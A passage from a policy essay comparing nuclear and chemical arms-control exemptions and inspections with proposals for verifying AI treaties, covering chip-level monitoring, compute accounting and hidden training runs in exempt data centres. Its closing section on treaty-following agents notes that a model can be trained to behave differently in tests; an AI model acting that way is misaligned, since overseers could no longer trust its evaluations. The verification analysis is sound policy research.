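| Safeguards on civilian nuclear work | Not required | Required on all nuclear material |
| Other military uses, such as submarine reactors | No limits | Allowed, and the material can leave normal safeguards |

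This inequality nearly kept some important countries out. The US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967. They worried mainly about a commercial disadvantage, since inspectors might disrupt their power plants and see their trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem.

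President Lyndon Johnson responded that December that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to open all US nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance" (both quoted in Carter, 1978, *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*). Britain made a similar offer two days later.

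The agreement that followed was much weaker than Johnson's words suggested. The United States decides which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA chooses from that list. The United States can remove a facility that becomes involved in national security work, and can move nuclear material from an inspected plant to one that inspectors may not enter. When the agreement took effect in December 1980, the list had more than 200 facilities, and the IAEA first chose three for full inspection. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last updated in December 2020, more than 250 of the facilities it licenses had by then been eligible at some point, and the IAEA had inspected twelve.

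The other nuclear-weapon states eventually made voluntary offers too. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, notes that the Chinese, French and Russian offers were narrower, and that inspections in all five countries have been extremely limited. Hibbs mainly blames the cost. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that safeguarding all the nuclear material at about 875 sites in the five countries plus India, Israel and Pakistan would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The IAEA was then using 8,200 for its existing work. The agency would have learned little from the extra inspections, since it already knew that these states had nuclear weapons.

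For 2024, the IAEA concluded that material in the selected facilities of the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). One of these states could therefore move civilian material into its weapons programme and still receive the same finding, as long as it followed the withdrawal procedure.

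The offer placed very few constraints on the United States. Yet the State Department's history credits the American and British offers with helping to win over key industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance. The department has an interest in praising its own diplomacy, but the dates support part of its account. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before the United States had signed its safeguards agreement. Both were willing to rely on an American promise to accept limited constraints before the United States had carried it out.

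The offer worked because these countries had wanted their commercial competitors to face the same inspections, so it mattered little that American weapons laboratories stayed closed. A treaty that sent inspectors to AI companies would probably meet the same complaint. If the United States let inspectors into its own AI companies too, that might reassure firms in Paris or Seoul even if the Pentagon were exempt, but it would not reassure a government that feared the Pentagon's AI.

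The United States later allowed inspections of some military material. In 1993 President Bill Clinton said the country would put material it no longer needed for defence under safeguards, and inspectors gained access to highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, two sites that had produced material for bombs. This was a more meaningful step than opening a commercial power plant, but it covered only material the United States had already decided it could spare.

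### An exemption for submarines

The safeguards system also has an exemption for the armed forces of non-nuclear-weapon states. The NPT bans these states from making nuclear explosives but not from using reactors to power submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the treaty allows. The state has to confirm that none of the material will go into weapons, agree on the arrangements with the IAEA, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. It does not need the IAEA's approval for the military activity or have to share classified information about it.

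For about half a century this provision had little practical effect, because no non-nuclear-weapon state had a nuclear submarine. In 2021 Australia agreed to acquire eight with British and American help, which Darwish (2024) describes as the first use of the provision. Brazil is building its own, and South Korea began seeking nuclear submarines in late 2025.

In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards System*, Rauf (2026) calls paragraph 14 a loophole and expects the three programmes to put several tonnes of enriched uranium beyond the IAEA's normal accounting. Some of it will be weapons-grade, and the agency considers 25 kilograms of that enough for one bomb. South Korea's record adds to the concern. In 2004 the country admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in experiments it had not reported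 to the IAEA.

The UK government (2025) replied to such criticism in a statement to the IAEA's board, saying that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval reactors and that the agency would keep oversight of Australia's material throughout the submarines' lives. The design partly supports this, since Australia will receive sealed reactors that never need refuelling and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Rauf asks whether a later Australian government could reverse those promises. It could, but it would still have to cut open a welded reactor and process the fuel before it had material for a bomb, and the suppliers would probably notice.

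It is hard to tell whether one country's use of the exemption encouraged the others. Brazil's programme is decades older than Australia's, and South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour that is developing its own submarines. But Australia, Britain and the United States have made it harder to object when other countries use the exemption. According to Rauf, they first said they would set the highest standard for everyone, but after China and others opposed this, they said they were setting one only for themselves.

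Paragraph 14 still requires more of states than the military exclusion in the EU's AI Act does. A state that uses it has to notify an international agency and report how much material it has taken out, so other governments at least know how much they cannot see. A European army that moves an AI system into exempt use does not have to tell anyone.

### Why has the treaty lasted?

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

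North Korea is the only member to have announced that it was leaving. It gave notice in 1993, suspended that notice, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. The other members have never settled its legal status, so the count of 191 includes it. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), IAEA inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009.

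Iran may be the next country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and the two countries attacked again in February 2026. On November 12, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of whether to leave the treaty (刁 and 沙达提, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, Xinhua, 2026). Eleven days later, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the leadership decided on one (*Fars*, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026).

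The members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They last succeeded in 2010, and have since failed three times in a row for the first time, in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces these failures to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue. If so, the treaty's unequal duties were not the immediate cause.

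Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The drafts of the 2026 document support this. According to the United Nations, the last draft no longer criticised the expansion of nuclear arsenals or mentioned a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It had also dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, six months before Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen. The text still failed, despite these concessions to the exempt states.

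The treaty may have lasted because states will accept unequal rules if they gain enough from them. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, and the IAEA's inspections help to show that they don't. Such a country may prefer an unfair treaty to a region where many states have nuclear weapons. Hibbs adds that most non-nuclear-weapon states have cared much more about disarmament than about equal inspections.

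Another explanation is that power, protection and the promise of disarmament held the treaty together despite its inequality. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, while Japan and West Germany could rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. When members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also agreed on disarmament goals, including a ban on nuclear tests. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, shows how reluctant some governments had been at the start. Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option, and Brazil, which saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty, did not join until 1998.

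Both explanations are partly right. Ireland and Indonesia had no nuclear-armed protector but stayed in the treaty, so protection can't explain every case. The nuclear-weapon states have only partly kept their promise to disarm. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but these states are now modernising their arsenals. Many frustrated members have joined a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, without leaving the NPT.

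North Korea and Iran both faced a hostile nuclear power. In November, Iran's Assembly of Experts complained about threats from the country's enemies and about international bodies it no longer trusted. Iran's delegate in New York had also accused the United States, Britain and France of breaking their duty to disarm, but Iran had tolerated that for half a century without leaving the treaty. States may tolerate another state's exemption as long as they don't think that state will use its advantage against them. After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their commitments indefinitely.

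The NPT's record nearly refutes the strict version of the precondition claim, since more than 180 countries gave up nuclear weapons by treaty while five openly kept theirs. The moderate version, that a promise is credible only where the state has bound itself, fits the record better. Non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspections of the activities their promise covers, and other states mostly believe them. The five nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm has no inspectors and no deadline, and other states doubt it most. But the five also promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, again without inspection, and other states largely trust that promise, apart from disputes over American and Russian weapons stationed in allied countries. None of the five wants more countries to have the bomb, so they have little to gain by breaking it.

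The treaty is a poorer guide to promises between two exempt states, such as those between China and the United States in Shenzhen. It did not limit how many warheads Washington and Moscow could aim at each other. That required separate agreements with their own verification, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. An AI treaty on the same model might stop other countries from building certain systems, but the two leading AI powers would still have the same reasons to distrust each other.

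### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all 193 members. They have to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and inspectors visit both military sites and private chemical plants. The convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A government with a warehouse full of a nerve agent's ingredients therefore has to be able to explain what they are for. The AI Act does nearly the opposite, because a military purpose exempts a system from the law.

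One of the permitted purposes is law enforcement, including riot control. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding about 800 people. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Governments disagreed about whether the law enforcement exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 the treaty's members voted, over Russian and Chinese objections, that it did not cover spraying them as aerosols. Clarifying this one exception took 19 years, even though the treaty has its own inspectorate and an annual conference. A vague exception for "national security" in an AI treaty could stay unclear for at least as long.

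The American exemptions that India and Russia took steps to copy differ because Congress added them to duties that other countries had accepted in full. The effect of the president's power to refuse an inspection is hard to measure because, in the convention's first 27 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, the kind it was meant to block. Fear of an American refusal can't be the main reason, since nobody requested a challenge inspection in countries without such a law either. Governments seem to regard a request as a serious accusation that could embarrass them if inspectors found nothing and might prompt a request against them in return.

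The American ban on sending chemical samples abroad does clearer harm. Inspectors who have to test a sample on site are limited to the equipment they can carry, and can't ask a second laboratory to settle a dispute. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the convention's inspectors to take samples to independent laboratories in other countries. The laboratories confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent, which made the result much harder to dismiss as British propaganda. A country that keeps its samples at home can't use independent laboratories abroad to prove its innocence.

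The convention still achieved its main aim. Its members destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The worst breaches also had little to do with exemptions. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Syria had hidden part of its programme when it declared its weapons, and did not invoke a national security clause.

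An exemption makes cheating easier to hide, although a determined government could lie and cheat without one. A state that turns inspectors away without a legal right to do so looks guilty, but an exemption lets it say that it is only using its rights. In the earlier inequality, the exemption lowers *q*, because inspectors see less, and may also lower *c*, because the state can keep them out without admitting anything.

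### The same models, chips and companies

Physical clues help nuclear and chemical inspectors tell civilian work from military work. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. If a state removes uranium from a civilian plant, the accounts show a shortfall. An army can copy a civilian AI model onto a military network without removing anything from the civilian version, so inspectors would find no shortfall.

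AI chips are easier to count than copies of a model, but counting them reveals little about how their owner uses them. A data centre can serve a bank in the morning and analyse satellite images for an air force in the afternoon. Knowing who developed a model is also not enough to tell whether its use is civilian or military, since the companies that sell chatbots to the public also sell to defence ministries, with or without limits in the contract.

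Even an unmodified commercial model can do an intelligence agency's work. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a late 2025 operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of a hacking campaign against about 30 targets. The group built its own software around the model.

Governments can also quickly change which models they treat as security matters. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model for general use, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to it and to a related model, Mythos 5. Because complying selectively was difficult, Anthropic suspended both models for every customer. The order cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary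 scheme for the US government to preview powerful models before anyone else. The threshold that decides which models qualify is classified, so other governments can't predict which American models will count as a security matter next.

Civilian rules can also affect the armed forces, because the boundary between civilian and military AI is unclear. Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argues that exemptions are "at best" porous for a dual-use technology, and warns defence officials that civilian law will affect which tools they can buy, what those tools cost and how courts view their use. If a company has to test a model before selling it in Europe, an army that buys the same model benefits from the tests.

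The Atlantic Council presents this mainly as a risk for armies, but it might mildly reassure a rival. The reassurance is limited because a test for a chatbot may show whether it gives dangerous advice to the public, but not how well it distinguishes a tank from a tractor. An army with enough money can also ask for a version without the civilian safeguards, or retrain an openly available model itself.

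### "Exclusively" in practice

The word "exclusively" makes the AI Act's military and national security exclusion narrower for products than for uses, which becomes clearer if one follows a single system as it changes hands. Suppose a company builds drone software that recognises people and vehicles:

| Step | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the software only to an army, which uses it for scouting | No |
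| The army lends it to the border police, who use it to detect people crossing a frontier | Yes, to the police use |
| The police return it, and the army uses it to find targets | No |
| The company also sells the software to civilian rescue services | Yes, to the product, but not to the army's use of it |
| The army retrains its own copy only for targeting | No |

Each answer follows fairly easily from the text, but the practical problem is knowing which step the system has reached. It's possible that nobody outside the army and the police knows about the loan, and the exclusion doesn't require either to report it. To check that the software complies, the police may need records of how the company trained and tested it. If the company built the software solely for an army, it may never have made those records in the form the Act requires, or the army may have classified them.

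Information can cross the boundary too. If the army retrains its targeting software on pictures taken by the border police, images of people crossing a border will be used to train a weapon. Software trained to spot fighters in a war zone could also be used at a border, where it may misjudge civilians.

A strict reading of "exclusively" therefore helps the public a lot, because a company can't escape the law by also selling to a defence ministry. It is much less help to a foreign government, which wants to know about the uses in the third and fifth rows.

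The range of exempt purposes can also grow. Prabu and Wisniak describe how France began using algorithms to analyse large sets of communications data for signs of terrorism under a 2015 law. A 2024 law extended the method, as an experiment, to suspected foreign interference. Foreign interference is a real threat, but a broader and vaguer category than terrorism. Outsiders also know little about how the algorithms work. A 2015 promise that excluded national security uses would have excluded more of them by 2024, even with the same wording.

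### Facial recognition at Hungary's Pride events

In 2025 Hungary banned Pride events and allowed its police to use facial recognition to identify people who took part. The AI Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places had taken effect that February, and its few exceptions don't cover identifying people who attend a banned march.

Prabu and Wisniak write that the Hungarian measures enabled live identification and may directly breach the ban. Much depends on timing, because the ban covers systems that identify people at once or without significant delay, while the Act has lighter rules for police who compare recorded images with a database afterwards. If officers film a march and run the pictures through a database that evening, a government could argue that this isn't live identification, although the difference might matter little to the marchers. Three civil liberties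 groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, where Prabu and Wisniak work, urged the European Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary.

As of February 2026, Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption, but Prabu and Wisniak fear that it easily could. The EU's Court of Justice might reject such a claim. In a case on stored telephone and internet data, it ruled that a threat to national security must be "genuine and present or foreseeable", and a peaceful march would be unlikely to meet that standard. But the ruling also allowed governments to keep everyone's data for a limited time, and no court has yet decided whether the same test applies to AI.

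Hungary may not have needed the exemption. Its police could use the technology first and leave others to prove a breach, which can take years when the Commission has to take a member state to court. Claiming the exemption might have made things harder for the government, which would have had to explain how a Pride march threatened the state. The AI Act already covered the Hungarian police, so removing the Act's national security exemption would not have settled this dispute or made the Commission act faster.

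## Can outsiders check a government's AI?

Even if a law covered every agency, foreign governments would still be unsure whether the agencies obeyed it. A state could reassure them by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Armies rarely agree to this, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

### How much openness is too much?

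Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state can arm in secret while a rival tries to watch it. An agreement between them will hold only if the rival has a good enough chance of catching a breach to deter the first state from cheating. But inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

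If the rival's spies and satellites can catch a breach, the two states can agree without inspections. If they can't, the states need a level of access that catches breaches without revealing too much else. If no such level exists, they reach no agreement, even though a limit would have left both better off.

Take the government from the earlier illustration, which would gain 4 from a breach and lose 10 if someone discovered it. The chance of discovery has to be above 0.4 to deter it. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to its rival, which will abandon it if inspections offer a military advantage worth more than that. The numbers might look like this at two different sites:

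| Access | Chance of catching a breach | Rival's advantage at a site with few other secrets | Rival's advantage at a site with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors count equipment | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inspectors make supervised visits | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Inspectors go anywhere at any time | 0.9 | 4 | 9 |

Supervised visits work at the first site but reveal too much at the second. Counting equipment misses too many breaches at the second site, so no method works there.

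Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse at military bases and government weapons plants, where other secrets are close to what inspectors need to see. They use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to military bases. So an exemption for the armed forces may sometimes cover sites where the two sides could never have agreed on inspections.

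Outsiders can also misread a government's refusal to allow inspections. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was then trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. A government that keeps foreigners out of a military data centre may likewise be trying to protect the site rather than hide a breach of an agreement.

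### Technology that looks civilian

The trade-off also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the military and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widely used.

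| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970, with several successful treaties | Warships and aircraft, with treaties that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites, with almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies. Five fell into the last category, which they call a "dead zone", and only one of those five produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspections and did not stop the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

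Talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the dead zone works. In 1978 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the planned American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted the Shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to prove it, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections close enough to tell whether a spacecraft was a weapon would expose too much about its own satellites.

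Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs may look much the same whether it serves a traffic department or an air force. An inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which might learn about every other system built from the same code.

Their forecast is less certain than their historical findings. Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, which include much of military AI. They also focus on source code, which is easy to hide, but training a large model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power, which are harder to hide.

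A technology that is hard to check can also become easier to check. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Researchers who want AI chips to report their activity are, in effect, trying to bring about a similar change on purpose.

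### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on trucks that could move at night, so satellites weren't enough to verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own plants.

The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. American inspectors stayed at the gates of one Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, which still made a type of missile that the treaty allowed. They needed to check whether each missile leaving the factory was banned, but the Soviet Union didn't want them to study the design of the permitted type. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans used a radiographic imaging system called CargoScan. Coe and Vaynman explain that the sensor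 could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

Better equipment only partly explains the agreement. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Defence ministries may therefore overstate the value of some of their secrets, and a political leader can overrule them.

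New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles, gave each missile a unique identifier and allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten of those could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design but had to cover each one separately, according to *New START Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation.

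The negotiators also wrote limits that inspectors could check. They counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more, because both countries kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count. An AI treaty might similarly limit the number of chips at a base, which inspectors can count, instead of the capability of the software there.

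None of these inspections takes place today. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to NTI, the United States later accused Russia of violations and left the treaty in 2019. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. New START expired on February 5, 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but Trump did not accept.

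The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor have begun. In their Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The United States, China and Russia, whose armies an AI treaty would most need to cover, therefore have no treaty in force for inspecting each other's nuclear forces, which are far easier to count than software.

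### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with weapons that a country could hide in an ordinary-looking building. Its challenge inspections can reach any facility, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, and that includes military bases. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only specially designated inspectors to carry them out.

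To make this acceptable, the convention allows managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that let a state protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of visiting them all. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way.

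Random inspections are more likely to detect large breaches than small ones. Suppose a site has 20 rooms and inspectors may pick 5. If the banned work occupies one room, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If it occupies four rooms, the chance is about 72%. Random inspections could therefore work well for large training runs, which would fill many rooms with chips, but less well for a small targeting program that runs on a single server.

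Covering screens and logging off computers would also hide much of what an AI inspector needs to see. A chemical inspector can find out what a tank contains by taking a sample, but an AI inspector could not learn what an army's servers do by looking at them while they are logged off. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 27 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a government that was hiding something.

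### Six ways to check AI chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check each other's large AI projects, those that use thousands of AI chips for months. They say inspectors have to confirm both that a state's declared work is what the state claims and follows the rules, and that the state has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

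They propose six layers of checks. The table applies these to a military data centre:

| Layer | What it could show | Secrets at risk | State of development in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Potentially all of those, if the protections fail | Some versions in common use, but not secure enough against a determined state |
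| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Models and data, if a device leaks | Technical and security problems unsolved |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | When the army is busy, and any work that inspectors rerun | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Undeclared projects and false reports | Whatever staff know | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
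| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Staff identities and accidental disclosures | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and orders | Whatever spies can find | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, because a government that cheated would have to get past several largely independent layers. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a breach, all six together would have an 88% chance. An exemption that kept inspectors and their devices out of a military data centre, and barred its staff from talking to them, would leave only intelligence gathering. The chance would then fall to 30%, too low to deter the government in the earlier example. The layers would be less independent than this calculation assumes, since a government that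 can intimidate its staff weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

The layers that need no new technology face a legal obstacle. A soldier who told a foreign inspector about a secret project would usually be committing a crime, so a whistleblower programme for military AI would need a domestic law that made such reports legal.

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider two methods. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also prove their rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres from the server.

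The second method protects an army's secrets because it reveals no exact address. For the same reason, it might not distinguish a chip in a civilian data centre from one on a base across town. It would also fail if someone extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that can report on their own use and, if their owners agree, limit it. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processors could combine their records into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without disclosing the exact number or the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys and might disable the chip.

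The processor could also block work that breaks agreed rules, and several states might have to approve any change to those rules. An army would probably accept a chip that reports sooner than one that foreign governments could help switch off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that armies could use such chips to show how they had trained their own models. A state could also promise to run certain civilian models only in known civilian data centres, which would help with the problem of armies copying civilian models.

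All of this depends on hardware that rivals trust. Petrie and colleagues want an open design that anyone can audit and a case that can withstand tampering by a hostile state. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. They warn that most of the methods they survey need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If a state exempts its military sites, rivals can't use physical access as a substitute at the sites where they would most want it.

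### What a 5% exemption can hide

A small exemption can cover a large amount of computing. Suppose a country declares one million AI chips and exempts 5% of them for national security. If each exempt chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip from 2022 manages in practice, then:

- 5% of 1,000,000 chips is 50,000 chips.
- 50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
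- 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) is 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days.

In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The exempt chips could perform that many operations in two months while inspectors correctly found that the other 950,000 chips were following the rules.

| Share of chips exempt | Exempt chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
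|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 289 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 days |

The calculation assumes that the army uses all its exempt chips for one run and can link them efficiently. An army that needed most of them for daily work would take longer. But newer chips are faster, and better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A threshold that seems safe when states sign a treaty may therefore be too high a few years later.

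Gaps in a data centre's records can hide a banned run, just as an exemption can. In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check it, and the state shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours. One million chips provide 24 million chip-hours a day, so 5% of their time over 58 days would be enough for such a run.

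One of their proposals could limit the damage without exposing the army's software. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but much less to produce text with one. Inspectors could therefore divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A single group would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment to check this, but not the code.

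This looks like the best available compromise for exempt data centres. It would let a rival rule out some of the largest secret training runs without revealing the army's current operations. It would not stop an army from adapting an existing model or using one to pick targets, and it may become less effective as researchers find ways to train models over slower connections.

### Did a person approve the strike?

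Checks on training do little to verify a promise like the one Bessent described. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, whereas software in a drone may choose a target in a fraction of a second on a single chip. Scher and Thiergart think the use of trained models is hard to monitor because inspectors have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping a model inside one secure data centre and monitoring the centre closely, but a drone that has to work without a radio link needs its own copy.

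Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't inspect a technology, they might regulate behaviour instead and look for its effects. That could work for a promise not to attack power grids, because a blackout would at least prompt an investigation. It doesn't work for a promise to require human approval of targets, because a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target.

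The state could keep records instead. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and did. The army would give an international body a short code calculated from each record. If anyone later altered the record, it would no longer match its code. After a suspicious strike, the body could ask for the record of that strike and check it against the code. The other records would stay secret, although the number of codes might reveal how often the army was attacking.

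Such a record could show that someone pressed a button, but not that the person had enough time or information to say no. A lack of time or information was reportedly the problem when American forces hit the school in Minab. A government could also create false approvals from the start or leave out attacks it expected nobody to notice. The method is therefore better for settling disputes about known strikes than for finding secret ones.

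The narrow version of the Shenzhen understanding may be easier to check than the broad one. Launching a major operation involves meetings, orders and troop movements over days or weeks, and foreign intelligence services already look for these. They may find some evidence that people made the decision. They would be unlikely to find such evidence for each of the thousands of smaller decisions that an air-defence system makes.

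### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Treaty-following AI, described earlier, would build the check into the software, because the agents would refuse orders that breach a treaty. If an army relied on such agents, a leader who wanted to break the treaty would have to work around them.

Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably build this into current AI systems after a few years of work, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Even a system that worked would not reassure a rival by itself. The rival would need to know that:

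1. the agent refuses reliably, including in situations that nobody tested
2. the agent that inspectors tested is the one the army uses
3. the army has no other agents without the same limits
4. nobody will retrain or replace the agent in a crisis.

The first is hard because a developer can train a model to behave differently in tests. Petrie and colleagues call building evaluations that can withstand this a very difficult open problem. An agent also has to recognise a breach before it can refuse to commit one, and it may depend on its operators for the facts. The treaty has to be clear too, because an agent told to keep humans "involved" in military decisions would have to decide for itself what that meant.

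The second condition is the easiest to meet. Some chips can run software in a sealed area that the owner can't secretly change, so a state could show that the model in use matches the one that inspectors tested. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this check soon but doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a well-equipped government.

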